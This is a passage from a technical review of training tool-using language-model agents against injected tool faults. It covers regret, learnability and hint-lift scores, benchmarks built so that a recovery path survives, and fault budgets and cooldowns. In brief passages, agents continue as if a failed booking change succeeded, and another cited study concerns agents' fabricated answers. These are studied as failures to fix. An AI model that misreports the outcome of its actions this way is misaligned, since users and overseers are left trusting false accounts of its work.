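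With a 30-billion-parameter model, the agent's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, and from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of function calling. In a separate experiment with generated games, Liu and colleagues replaced the designer's reward with one based on how far the agent's success differed from its recent average. This replacement reward can favour environments the agent cannot solve as much as ones it has mastered. It raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 5.7 points, compared with 8.1 for the reward that included regret.

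This is encouraging but indirect evidence for regret. Regret made up only 40% of the designer's reward, and the other 60% depended on the agent winning between 40% and 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues didn't test a designer rewarded only for the agent's failures. SPADE's designer also finishes before the episode starts, so it never chooses when a tool breaks.

A fault adversary could use hints like SPADE's instead of training a separate antagonist, but the hints should not reveal facts that the agent has no way to find out. SPADE's hints for tool tasks are plans, such as looking up a record before updating it, and the agent still has to find the details by calling tools. For a payment timeout, a similar plan would be "check the ledger before paying again", which helps only if the agent has a ledger to check. If the hint were "the charge went through", the agent could succeed even when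 it had no way to find this out itself, and regret would reward the adversary for a fault that the agent could only guess about without the hint.

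## Where regret misleads and what can replace it

An adversary rewarded for regret usually has to estimate it, and a poor estimate can lead the adversary to avoid useful faults or keep choosing useless ones. Even exact regret can mislead, because some of it comes from facts the agent cannot find out.

### An antagonist that also fails

PAIRED scores a recoverable fault the same as an impossible one when both agents fail. If neither agent has learned to start again after a session reset at step 3 of the flight booking, the measured regret is zero. The adversary then has no incentive to choose that reset again, so neither agent practices recovering from it.

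Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) ran into a similar problem in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*. Their adversary built websites from 40 ready-made parts, such as text boxes, menus and shopping carts, and two agents had to enter the right details. PAIRED failed to learn in this setting, according to the paper partly because the two agents often score almost the same, especially early in training. Regret is then close to zero, so the adversary learns little about which websites are useful.

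Their repair drops the fixed roles. Whichever agent scores higher on a website counts as the antagonist, and the regret is

Regret = max(R_A, R_P) − ½(R_A + R_P)

where R_A and R_P are the two agents' scores. This equals half the gap between them, whichever is ahead. If the protagonist has learned to start again after a reset and the antagonist hasn't, PAIRED's regret is −1 and the adversary avoids the fault. The new formula gives 0.5, so the adversary keeps choosing the fault and the weaker agent gets to practise.

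When both agents fail, the new formula still gives zero. Gur and colleagues therefore added a term that ties the size of the website to the better agent's score. It pushes the adversary to add fewer parts while that score is negative and more once it is positive. A fault adversary could similarly leave more calls alone until the agents begin to succeed. The term multiplies the adversary's choices by the score, so the reward scale matters. The web agents scored −1 for a failed task, but a failed booking scores zero, so the term would vanish when both agents fail.

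Both changes helped, and together they produced agents that completed more than 80% of the easiest tasks on unseen websites, including login forms and flight bookings. But Dennis and colleagues had found that in mazes, letting the better agent serve as the antagonist worked less well than keeping the roles fixed, so the benefit may depend on the task.

### Training three learners at once

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines why PAIRED often does worse than its theory suggests. The adversary's target keeps changing because both agents change as they train. The adversary also gets its reward only after finishing a whole design, which in the paper's mazes meant setting more than 169 parameters. A fault schedule for nine calls is much smaller, but one for a 97-call episode like the database agent's is closer in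 size.

Training went wrong in two ways. In mazes, the adversary settled too early on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing game, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist and never caught up. The early tracks were too hard for the protagonist, and the adversary then moved to simple tracks that the antagonist drove well but the protagonist still couldn't drive. After five million training steps, the protagonist couldn't drive a plain round track. Regret didn't reveal this failure, because the tracks were solvable and the performance gap between the agents was real.

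Mediratta and colleagues gave all three learners an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping their choices varied. They also trained the protagonist to copy the antagonist's actions to help it catch up. In one set of 12 unseen mazes, PAIRED's average success rate was 24%. The bonus alone raised it to 45%, copying alone lowered it to 18%, and the two together raised it to 59%. Robust PLR, which generates random mazes and replays those with the highest estimated regret, reached 64%. On the racing tracks, a version in which the two agents copied each other beat Robust PLR.

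An entropy bonus is easy to add to a fault adversary. Having the protagonist copy the antagonist is riskier, because it assumes that both agents see the same replies. If the antagonist could read the payment ledger and the protagonist couldn't, the antagonist would always know whether to pay again. The protagonist would copy its decisions without that information, so it would learn only to guess.

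### Regret that training cannot remove

That difference in information also distorts regret. Suppose the adversary makes the card charge time out, and half the time the charge goes through anyway. An antagonist that can see the ledger always completes the booking, but a protagonist that can't has to guess whether the charge went through. It guesses right half the time, so regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains.

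This stops the protagonist from improving elsewhere. At first, the protagonist handles the reset at step 3 badly, so regret there is above 0.5 and the adversary chooses it. Once the protagonist recovers from more than half of these resets, the payment timeout has the higher regret and the adversary switches to it. The adversary returns to the reset only if the protagonist gets worse at handling it. The protagonist's recovery rate therefore stays at about 50%, although it could approach 100% with more practice.

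Regret can mislead even when the antagonist can't read the ledger. It compares the agent with the best policy for each schedule separately, but no single policy without access to the ledger is best both when the charge goes through and when it doesn't. Luck also inflates PAIRED's estimate, which uses the antagonist's best score. An antagonist that guesses at random in eight attempts has a more than 99% chance of being right at least once, so the measured regret is close to 0.5 even if the two agents are identical.

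With tool faults, a developer could remove much of this regret by giving the adversary less control. The adversary could make the charge time out, but the injector would decide at random, in each attempt, whether the charge went through. With even odds, no policy without access to the ledger could average more than 0.5. An agent that guesses would have zero regret, provided the antagonist has the same tools and the estimate uses the antagonist's average score instead of its best.

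Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the general problem regret stagnation. Their simplest example has two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent scores 1 for reaching it and −1 for missing it. The agent has to guess, which averages 0 against a best score of 1, so regret is 1. The example also includes ordinary mazes, where scores range from 0 to 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9. The adversary ends up choosing only the T-shaped mazes, and the agent hardly ever practises on the others.

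The result is starker in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The adversary decides whether the agent can see which one it is. A correct pull scores 1 and a wrong one −1, or 10 and −10 if the answer is hidden. Guessing at a hidden answer has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret for a visible answer is at most 2. Beukman and colleagues trained agents with an adversary that had access to exact regret. The adversary hid the answer almost every time, and the agents then failed even when they could see the correct lever.

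### How ReMiDi continues learning

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, runs the regret game several times and narrows it each time:

1. An adversary and an agent train on regret until they stop improving, or for a fixed number of steps.
2. The algorithm freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments the adversary chose.
3. A new adversary chooses from the remaining environments. The agent learns only in situations that it can tell apart from the frozen ones.
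4. The process repeats until the adversaries have covered every environment, or for a small number of rounds, such as four.

A situation here means everything the agent has seen and done so far. In the booking example, the first round would end with the agent guessing after a payment timeout, and ReMiDi would freeze that guess. The next adversary couldn't choose the payment timeout again, so it would return to the reset at step 3. The agent can tell from the session-expired message that it is in a different situation, so it is still free to learn how to start again.

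Beukman and colleagues prove that, if each round reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its original guarantee on worst-case regret. The worst regret among the environments not yet chosen can only fall or stay the same. In the lever game, ReMiDi's agents guessed when the answer was hidden and always pulled the right lever when it was visible. They also did much better than agents from ordinary regret training on simulated walking robots, with an average score of 257 compared with −50 on the four-legged "ant".

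The method requires knowing which situations can arise in which environments. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their small tests, but two conversations between a language model and its tools rarely match word for word. If the algorithm compared full transcripts, it would treat every payment timeout as new and freeze nothing. A developer would have to compare coarser features, such as the sequence of tools called and the types of reply.

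Beukman and colleagues also designed their tests to produce stagnation, and note that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could do well in all the environments, and another is that the regret estimates were too inaccurate for the adversary to find the hopeless cases. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. Tool environments seem especially prone to it, because lost replies are an ordinary fault and many services offer no way to check what happened.

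### Choosing faults by learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two widely used regret estimates that need only one agent. Both compare the agent's results with its own predictions of its score. They calculated both estimates for 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One estimate rose slightly with the success rate, and the other was so noisy that it often favoured levels the robot had already mastered. The likely cause is that the robot saw little of its surroundings and predicted its score badly.

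Their replacement for regret is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate at a task. Learnability rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.09 at p = 0.1 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, then falls to 0 at p = 1. The factor p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Their product is also the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1, so it is zero in exactly the cases where group-relative training learns nothing.

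Sampling For Learnability, the method from Rutherford and colleagues, runs the current agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. It trains the agent on a mix of these and new random levels, and repeats the selection regularly. To test robustness, they generated 10,000 solvable levels and evaluated each trained agent on the ones where it did worst. Their method beat the regret-based methods on this test in both single-robot navigation and mazes.

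Rutherford and colleagues also chose levels by failure rate, 1 − p, from a pool containing only solvable levels. The best policy always succeeds on a solvable level, so failure rate is close to true regret there, and it worked about as well as learnability. When the pool also contained unsolvable levels, the same score did badly because it favoured them. So even a minimax-style score can be useful for choosing faults if something else removes the impossible ones first.

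The table compares regret and learnability for several faults in the booking. The payment timeout entry is for the case where the agent has no ledger and the adversary decides whether the charge goes through.

| Fault | Success rate | True regret | Learnability | Can practice help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset at step 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Reset at step 3, never yet recovered | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | Yes |
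| Reset at step 3, sometimes recovered | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Reset at step 3, often recovered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Payment timeout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| Early timeout, mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

Learnability doesn't distinguish faults that are impossible to recover from from those the agent hasn't yet learned to handle, since the success rate is zero in both cases. This matters little in the short run, because the agent learns nothing from a group of failed attempts either way. It matters more over a whole training run, because the agent may never practise the reset at step 3 unless it first learns to recover from an easier one, such as a reset at step 1, which leaves it two spare calls.

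The payment timeout shows another weakness, because pure guessing gets the highest possible learnability score. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic environments, where a mix of successes and failures can't come from luck in the environment. A fault injector that acts at random breaks that condition, as does an adversary that changes a hidden fact between attempts.

The method also needs many extra attempts, which took little time in a fast simulator. A single selection with 16 attempts at each of 5,000 fault schedules, and up to nine tool calls per attempt, could take 720,000 calls. A developer can avoid most of these calls by reusing the groups of attempts that training already produces, but the success rates would then cover only recently used schedules.

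### Aiming for a target success rate

*GenEnv*, which rewards a task generator for keeping the agent's success rate near 50%, uses almost the same measure. Its reward is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where p̂ is the measured success rate and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from the target. Since p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)², the tasks closest to 50% are also the tasks with the highest learnability. *GenEnv* also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the average squared size of a training update is roughly proportional to p(1 − p).

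The generator learned to hit the target. The agent's success rate on generated tasks started at 13.8%, then stayed between about 40% and 60% for most of training. On a function-calling test, the trained generator produced an agent that scored 12.3% higher than one trained with an untrained generator, so training the generator toward the target helped more than new tasks alone.

This reward can't separate impossible tasks from unlearned ones either, because it is lowest whenever the agent always fails. *GenEnv* also calculates the success rate over a batch of variations on a task, which could hide impossible tasks. A batch of bookings with resets at step 1 in half of them and at step 6 in the rest could have a success rate close to 50%, and earn nearly the full reward, without containing any faults of medium difficulty. A fault adversary should therefore get a separate success rate for each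 schedule.

### Tasks that need a hint

A success rate of zero is ambiguous because it comes from one agent under one condition. *Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition by letting the agent try again with a hint. In this benchmark, published in October 2026, nine language models wrote interactive tasks for one another, each with a hint. They were prompted to write tasks that capable models would fail without the hint and pass with it. The hint lift is the increase in pass rate with the hint. *Environment Duels* measures this lift but does not reward the task writer for it, whereas SPADE rewards its designer for a similar gap.

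Each of the nine models wrote ten tasks, and all nine played each task from the same four starting states, with and without the hint. The model that wrote the task then saw some of the attempts and revised the task once.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without hint | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| Pass rate with hint | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| Hint lift, in percentage points | 6.3 | 13.4 |

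The pass rate with the hint hardly changed, so the revised tasks were harder but no less winnable. A minimax author would have no reason to keep that rate up. If the pass rates with and without the hint had fallen together, the hint lift would not have risen.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether hint lift predicts what a model learns. Four of the task writers each wrote 200 more tasks, and the team trained a separate copy of the model Qwen3.8-27B on each set, without hints. The table compares the model's hint lift on each writer's earlier tasks with the trained copy's average gain on five other benchmarks.

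| Author of the tasks | Hint lift before training | Average gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B itself | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Inkling-Small | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 | 0.1 |

The order is the same in both columns. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the hardest tasks of the nine models in the benchmark, yet Qwen3.8-27B learned almost nothing from them, so difficulty alone was a poor guide to how much a model would learn from a task. But four authors and one learner are weak evidence. Each hint lift in this table also comes from about 40 pairs of attempts, so the highest figure is a net gain of about seven attempts and the lowest is a net gain of about two.

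Of the three substitutes, only the hint test can sometimes tell an impossible task from one the agent hasn't learned yet. If the agent fails without a hint and succeeds with one, the task is possible and the agent has something to learn. If it fails both times, the task may be impossible or the hint may be bad. Jin and colleagues found that hints from the strongest models even turned 17.7% of the weakest models' successes into failures, often because the weaker models acted too soon on advice they couldn't carry out.

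A success with the hint also doesn't prove that the agent could have succeeded fairly without it. Jin and colleagues excluded three task instances that models had won only with the hint, after an audit found them invalid.

### A minimax adversary behind a filter

*COvolve* instead keeps the minimax reward and blocks unsolvable environments before they enter training. A language model writes several variations of an environment as code, and the system keeps the one in which the current agents succeed least often. The model must use handwritten checking functions that it may not change. In mazes with locked doors, a search confirms that the agent can collect the keys and reach the goal, and the program tries up to 1,000 layouts before giving up. In a two-dimensional navigation task, a similar function checks that every passage on the route is wide enough for the agent. For simulated driving,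 *COvolve* relies more on instructions, such as a ban on buses and trucks that might block the road.

*COvolve* also deals with forgetting, which is a risk when each new environment targets the latest weakness. It stores earlier policies and mixes them in the proportions that give the best result on the worst environment so far. In a simulated town the system hadn't used before, this mixture completed 71% of drives, compared with 62% for the latest policy alone. The policies are short programs, so they are easy to store. With language models, replaying earlier faults during training would probably take fewer resources than keeping many copies of the agent.

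Unlike the minimax reward, the filter separates cases that are impossible from those the agent has not yet learned, and it does so before the agent's first attempt. *COvolve* names regret as a possible replacement for these handwritten rules, but Rutherford and colleagues' comparison suggests that such rules are valuable whichever score the adversary uses. For the booking, a filter could reject any session reset that leaves fewer than six calls and let the adversary search freely among the rest.

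A filter that checks only whether a path to success exists would still let through the payment timeout without a ledger, because the right next call exists in both cases. *COvolve*'s mazes avoid this problem by showing the agent the entire grid. In a tool environment with hidden state, the filter has to check for a plan the agent could follow using only the replies it receives.

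## Building tasks so that a path to success survives

*COvolve*'s filter checks an environment after a language model has written it. A developer can instead list the ways to complete a task first, then allow only faults that leave at least one of them open. This guarantees that the task is solvable, so nobody has to guess from repeated failures whether success was possible.

### Counting paths through the booking

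Suppose the flight booking has two search tools and two payment tools, and either tool in each pair works. The agent can then complete the booking in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. An injector that can block any combination of these four tools for a whole episode has 2⁴ = 16 options, including blocking nothing. Seven of them block both tools in a pair, which makes the booking impossible. A rule that allows at most one blocked tool per pair leaves the other nine.

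The open path also has to fit within the call limit. The agent discovers a block only by calling the tool, so if one tool in each pair is blocked, it wastes two calls in total and needs eight of the nine allowed to complete the booking. If the agent retries each blocked tool once before switching, which is sensible when most errors are temporary, it needs ten calls and fails. The developer therefore has to allow for the calls a reasonable agent needs to find the open path.

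### ToolMaze: the solutions come before the request

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues used this approach to build ToolMaze, a benchmark published in June 2026. Each task starts as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which each point is a tool call, each arrow runs from one call to another that uses its output, and no route loops back on itself.

A language model picks tools from a library and assembles them into the graph, and a second model checks that the data passed between the tools makes sense. Software then lists all the valid paths, except redundant or needlessly long ones, and marks the shortest as the default. A model writes the user's request only after these steps. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the task enters the benchmark only if the reconstruction matches the original graph.

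The library has 270 tools and 126 groups of alternatives. Zhu and colleagues made 100 tasks at each of four levels of complexity.

| Structure of the task | Paths per task, on average | Calls per path, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A single chain | 1 | 5.3 |
| One step with a direct substitute | 2 | 5.8 |
| One chain of tools that can replace another | 2 | 6.7 |
| Several branches with alternatives | 6 | 11.0 |

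Each of the 400 tasks appears once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault, for a total of 2,000 test cases. A fault is either transient or permanent, and it produces either an error message or a false reply in the right format.

ToolMaze attaches the fault to whichever tool in a group the agent calls first and leaves the others working, so every agent that reaches the group encounters a fault and still has an alternative. If the injector always broke the same tool, an agent that chose a different one would never encounter the fault. In tasks with several branches, the rule applies to each branch separately. Agents can take up to 25 steps and the longest path has 15 calls, so there is room for detours.

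Tasks with a single chain have no alternatives, so a permanent fault makes them impossible. This happens in 200 of the 1,600 cases with faults, and in those cases ToolMaze counts stopping with an honest report as the right response.

### Open paths that agents miss

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models. The table shows how often the models recovered from the faults they encountered, when the prompt warned them that tools might fail.

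| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| False reply | 27.7% | 17.6% |

On average, recovery was about 37 percentage points lower when a fault gave no error message. Zhu and colleagues had a model generate the false replies and told it to make errors that common sense should be enough to catch, such as a negative price or a confirmed booking without a booking number. An attentive agent could therefore have noticed the errors without any hidden information.

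Agents often missed the open path when it was more complicated, even when they received an error message. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from 73% of permanent faults that came with an error message when the failed step had a direct substitute. The rate fell to 41% when the agent had to replace one chain of tools with another, and to 33% in tasks with several branches.

Agents failed to use an available path even more often in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment on fabricated answers. Every task had another route, but agents got past only 6.6% of permission errors. In a follow-up, the researchers let agents change the file permissions themselves, which the main experiment had prevented. DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. DeepSeek-V4 was evidently much better at fixing the permissions than at finding the alternative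 route.

A path to success does little for training if agents almost never take it. At a 6.6% success rate, about a third of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success.

### Keeping blocked tools separate from bad luck

Random faults make recovery hard to judge. An agent that retries blindly may succeed because the fault happened to clear, while one that sensibly switches tools may hit another fault. To avoid this, *Bench2Robust*, which Amazon researchers published in August 2026, sets which kind of recovery can work before each episode.

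In a retry episode, any fault in a tool on the original path is temporary. In a switch episode, the injector blocks one of several equivalent tools for the whole episode, so an agent that relies on that tool has to find another. The remaining episodes have no viable path.

Temporary faults occur at random. Each call to an unblocked tool has a 26% chance of returning an error and a 14% chance of returning a false reply, with at most five faults per episode and two in a row on any one tool. Blocked calls don't count towards these limits. Because temporary faults and blocking are separate mechanisms, a run of timeouts can't turn a retry episode into one where the tool never works.

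The injector chooses at random which of the equivalent tools to block, so the agent can't learn that the usual tool is always the broken one. But if the injector blocks a tool the agent wasn't going to use, the agent can complete a "switch" episode without switching. ToolMaze avoids this by choosing which tool to block only after the agent calls one.

### A curriculum in five phases

*Bench2Robust* trains agents on customer-service tasks for an online shop, such as exchanging an item or cancelling an order. It makes the episodes harder in five phases.

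| Phase | Most random faults | Retry episodes | Switch episodes | No viable path | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Average reward above 0.25 for three rounds |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% | Switching and success rates both above 25% |
| 3 | 5 | 60% | 40% | 0% | Switching and success rates both above 25% |
| 4 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 10% | Hands over in most impossible episodes, with no decline in the others |
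| 5 | 5 | 30% | 45% | 25% | Training ends in this phase |

The thresholds are low enough that an agent can reach phase 4 while still failing nearly three quarters of its tasks. They therefore ensure only that the agent has some successes to learn from before the curriculum adds the next difficulty.

Even when a path to success remained, an untrained model rarely recovered by chance, so the researchers added recovery information to its prompt during training. This information included substitute tools, rules for retrying and checking, and estimates of how often episodes had ended in success after each kind of error on each tool. The agent could then succeed more often, which gave reinforcement learning more successful episodes to reward.

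### What training added

The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 937 tasks and tested it on 402 held-out tasks. The table shows success rates on the held-out tasks, averaged over five test rounds.

| | Faults, standard tools | Faults, five extra tools | No faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.1% | 31.9% | 64.3% |
| After training | 26.4% | 38.8% | 64.5% |
| Base model with recovery information | 36.9% | 43.6% | 65.3% |
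| After training, with recovery information | 40.8% | 45.5% | 63.9% |

Training raised success under faults by 6.3 percentage points, even after the researchers removed the recovery information from the prompt, and did no measurable harm on undisturbed tasks. But giving the untrained model that information raised success by 16.8 points. The five extra tools, which offer other ways to look up the same data, were also associated with a larger gain than training, although the blocked tools differed between the two settings.

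After each test episode, the researchers updated the estimates in the recovery information according to whether the benchmark had judged the episode a success, feedback that a deployed agent might lack. In a separate comparison, which included the training tasks, the base model succeeded in 23.2% of episodes without the recovery information, 33.7% with substitutes and rules but no estimates learned from earlier episodes, 37.8% with fixed estimates and 41.6% with updated ones. This suggests that the updates were not the main source of the gain.

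All the results for the trained 4-billion-parameter model come from a single training run. The five rounds of testing show how much its scores vary by chance between rounds, but not how much they would vary between training runs. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also trained once, improved from 33.3% to 37.4% without the recovery information, which makes it less likely that the first gain was a fluke.

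*Bench2Robust* shows that training on this mixture can help, but not how much of the gain came from keeping a path to success open. It doesn't report training the same model on similar faults without controlling which episodes were solvable, so other parts of the method, such as the recovery information used during training, could account for some or all of the gain.

The trained model also did only slightly better in other settings. Without new recovery information, its success rate under faults rose by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a general test of function calling. The change on telecoms tasks was within the noise.

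### Errors that always mean nothing happened

The label on a *Bench2Robust* episode shows which tools are available. It doesn't guarantee that the agent can still complete the task after every call, because that also depends on what the calls have changed.

*Bench2Robust* assumes that a call answered with an error never ran. For example, a timeout on an order cancellation leaves the order unchanged, so the agent can safely resend the request. The benchmark leaves out lost acknowledgements and calls that only partly complete.

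The assumption makes retry episodes easy to guarantee, but it could teach the agent to retry when it shouldn't. According to the recovery information, the agent should retry a failed tool at least once before trying anything else. That is good advice for both lookups and payments in *Bench2Robust*. After a lost acknowledgement, however, retrying can duplicate a change that had already gone through, as it often did in *UndoBench*.

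ToolMaze makes a similar simplification. When it injects a fault, it returns a prepared reply instead of running the tool, even if the reply looks like a success. An agent that receives a booking confirmation without a booking number can therefore safely try again, whereas retrying with a real airline could buy a second ticket.

### A false price before an exchange

False replies can also close the path by leading the agent to make an irreversible mistake. The shop in *Bench2Robust* comes from τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench* (2024). In the original shop, an agent can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The exchange tool requires the order's status to be "delivered" and then changes it to "exchange requested", so a second exchange fails.

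Suppose a customer wants to exchange a lamp for the cheapest version in stock, and the two versions in stock cost $100 and $110. A false tool reply lists the $110 lamp at $88. That is 20% too low, which is within the 10–25% range that *Bench2Robust* uses for wrong values. The agent recommends that lamp, the customer agrees, and the agent submits the exchange. The tool accepts it because the lamp is in stock. No tool can restore the order's status, so the task is now impossible, but the episode is still labeled "original path viable".

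*Trajectory2Gym* (2026) documents a similar dead end in τ²-bench without any injected fault. A customer asked to return an office chair, then decided to exchange it instead. One agent had already submitted the return without waiting for confirmation, and the shop then rejected the agent's attempts to exchange the chair or cancel the order. Another agent waited for the customer to confirm and completed the exchange.

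When the false price appeared, the agent could still have recovered by looking the price up again. *Bench2Robust* draws each fault separately, so two false prices would rarely match, and an agent that repeats the lookup until two prices match would usually find the true one. But the penalty for making the same call three times discourages this, because it applies even if the agent completes the task. It also applies to an agent that sees two timeouts in a row and succeeds on the third try.

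*SSCBench* has a stricter rule for admitting false replies. For each false reply, the benchmark's developers must record a series of permitted calls that reveals the contradiction before the agent first relies on the false fact. The agent must be able to make these calls using only what it has seen. This nearly requires the fault to be recoverable on the agent's information, but the recorded calls don't have to complete the task. To use such faults in training, a developer would also need to show that a path to success remains after the check.

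Agents often fail to make the check. One *SSCBench* fault reports that a flight change succeeded when the reservation hasn't changed. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent went on as if the change had been made. It had already seen contrary evidence in only 17 of those 101 runs, and in 57 it never saw any. The agent could have checked in every run, so these failures are useful for training.

### The price of a guarantee

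An injector can leave an alternative open only if someone has built one. Zhu and colleagues wrote all 270 ToolMaze tools by hand. Each simulated tool looks up answers to valid inputs in prepared tables, which makes its behaviour repeatable but limits tasks to what the tables contain. A few also store earlier calls, so that, for example, a meeting slot disappears once the agent has booked it.

*Bench2Robust* needed much less new material because it started from an existing shop. It added five tools to the original 16, including a product search by name and a way to find a customer from an order number. All five only look things up, so they let the agent practice finding information another way but give it no new way to make an exchange or cancel an order. Substitutes for such actions are harder to build, because the developer also has to make sure that using both the original tool and its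 substitute doesn't make the same change twice.

Language models can do more of the task building if people check the result. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a model to write tasks and tools for ToolBench-X, which has 1,106 tasks and 4,956 tools. Every fault must leave at least one valid way to recover, such as retrying, using another tool or comparing sources. Human reviewers revise or remove cases that turn out to be irrecoverable. The best of twelve models solved 51.3% of the tasks.

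Reviewing even a small set of faults can take considerable work. *SSCBench* has 120 admitted faults, 30 of each of four types. For the type that misstates a product option, the developers replaced 16 of their initial choices after a final review and went through 84 candidates to fill the 30 places.

The list of paths is also reliable only if the agent is limited to a fixed set of tools. An agent with access to a command line can combine programs in ways that nobody listed. Missing a path does no harm if the developer only wants to confirm that a task is solvable, since one valid path is enough. But a solvable task can look impossible if the only remaining path is unlisted. For example, a capable agent might remove the fault itself by changing file permissions. A developer who rewards agents for stopping on "impossible" tasks would then punish the agent for solving one.

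### When an adversary chooses among the permitted faults

ToolMaze fixes its faults in advance, and *Bench2Robust* draws them at random. Neither uses a learned adversary to choose when faults occur, so their guarantees have not been tested against one that searches for gaps.

An adversary that times its faults could save its false replies for the price lookup just before the lamp exchange, and make two of them agree on $88. An agent that trusts two matching prices would choose the wrong lamp every time. Since no tool can fail more than twice in a row, three matching replies in a row would prove the price, but the third identical call would halve the agent's reward.

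A developer can close this gap by checking each fault when the adversary proposes it. The check has to start from the order's current state, the replies the agent has already seen and the calls it has left. It should reject a false price unless the agent can still find the correct one and complete the exchange, and the reward should not penalise the calls needed to do so. Even with this check, the adversary can still choose the moment when a careless agent is most likely to skip the second lookup.

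## Fault budgets and cooldowns

Limiting the adversary before the episode starts takes less work than checking each fault as the adversary proposes it, because each check requires the developer to find out what the agent can still do from the exact state it is in. A fault budget caps the number or strength of the faults in an episode. A cooldown sets a minimum number of undisturbed calls between faults.

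The simplest budget is a count, such as the cap on strikes in Lin and colleagues' attack on video-game agents. *Bench2Robust* also allows at most two consecutive faults on any one tool. That limit alone wouldn't cap the total, since two timeouts on the flight search and two on the travel policy already make four.

A budget can also limit the total strength of the faults. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) measures each disturbance as a fraction of the largest one allowed and subtracts that fraction from the budget. In the lamp exchange, suppose a false price may differ from the true one by up to 25% and the adversary has a budget of one. Showing the $110 lamp at $88 is a 20% change and uses 0.8 of the budget. Showing it at $99 uses only 0.4, and the lamp still looks cheaper than the $100 one. The budget therefore allows two matching false prices of $99, enough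 to mislead an agent that looks the price up twice.

### Timeouts and resets under the same limits

A count works well for timeouts in the flight booking, because the agent can survive any three of them but not four.

A count fails for session resets, because even a budget of one allows the fatal reset at step 4.

Suppose the budget allows two resets, the first at step t₁ and the second at step t₂ of the restarted booking. Together they use t₁ + t₂ calls, so the agent can finish only if t₁ + t₂ is at most 3. The only pairs (t₁, t₂) that meet this limit are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1).

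A cooldown might help by giving the agent time to recover. The table shows how cooldowns of different lengths affect the booking.

| Cooldown | Pairs of resets the agent can survive | Timeouts, with no cap on their number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 1 | Can be fatal |
| 1 clean call | 1 and 2 | Can be fatal |
| 2 to 5 clean calls | None | Always survivable |
| 6 clean calls | A second reset can't occur before the booking ends | Always survivable |

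A cooldown of two clean calls solves the problem for timeouts. The adversary can hit at most the first, fourth and seventh calls, which leaves the six clean calls the agent needs. But the same cooldown makes any two resets unrecoverable. After the first reset, the agent makes two clean calls, so the second reset comes at step 3 or later and destroys the work done since the first. Together, the two resets use up at least 1 + 3 = 4 calls, one more than the agent can spare.

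An adversary that times its faults perfectly gains nothing from the cooldown, because it could have waited anyway. A random schedule becomes more harmful, because the cooldown removes the mildest pairs of faults. Only a cooldown of six calls, the length of the whole task, rules out a second reset, and even then the first reset can be fatal.

Robotics researchers have also found that a limit on timing can fail to weaken an adversary. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated walking robots against an adversary with limited strength at each step, then also limited how much the disturbance could change between steps. They report that this second limit can make a learned adversary stronger. The adversary has fewer options to search, and a steady push in one direction can be harder to balance against than alternating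 pushes. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a version of this limit that loosens as disturbances accumulate, so attacks can intensify during an episode.

### The cost of repair

Resets take more calls to repair than timeouts. If repairing a fault never takes more than r calls, a budget of B faults is safe whenever the agent has at least B × r spare calls. The value of r is 1 for timeouts and 6 for resets in the booking, so one reset requires a call limit of 12 and two require 18. If a fault can lead the agent to buy a nonrefundable ticket, r has no upper limit, and no budget above zero is safe by this rule.

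Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004) make a similar distinction in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, calling a failure local if a short path leads from the state it causes to the state the action should have reached. A timeout is local because repeating the call once is enough to recover. A reset at step 6 sends the agent back to the start, six calls away from where it should have been.

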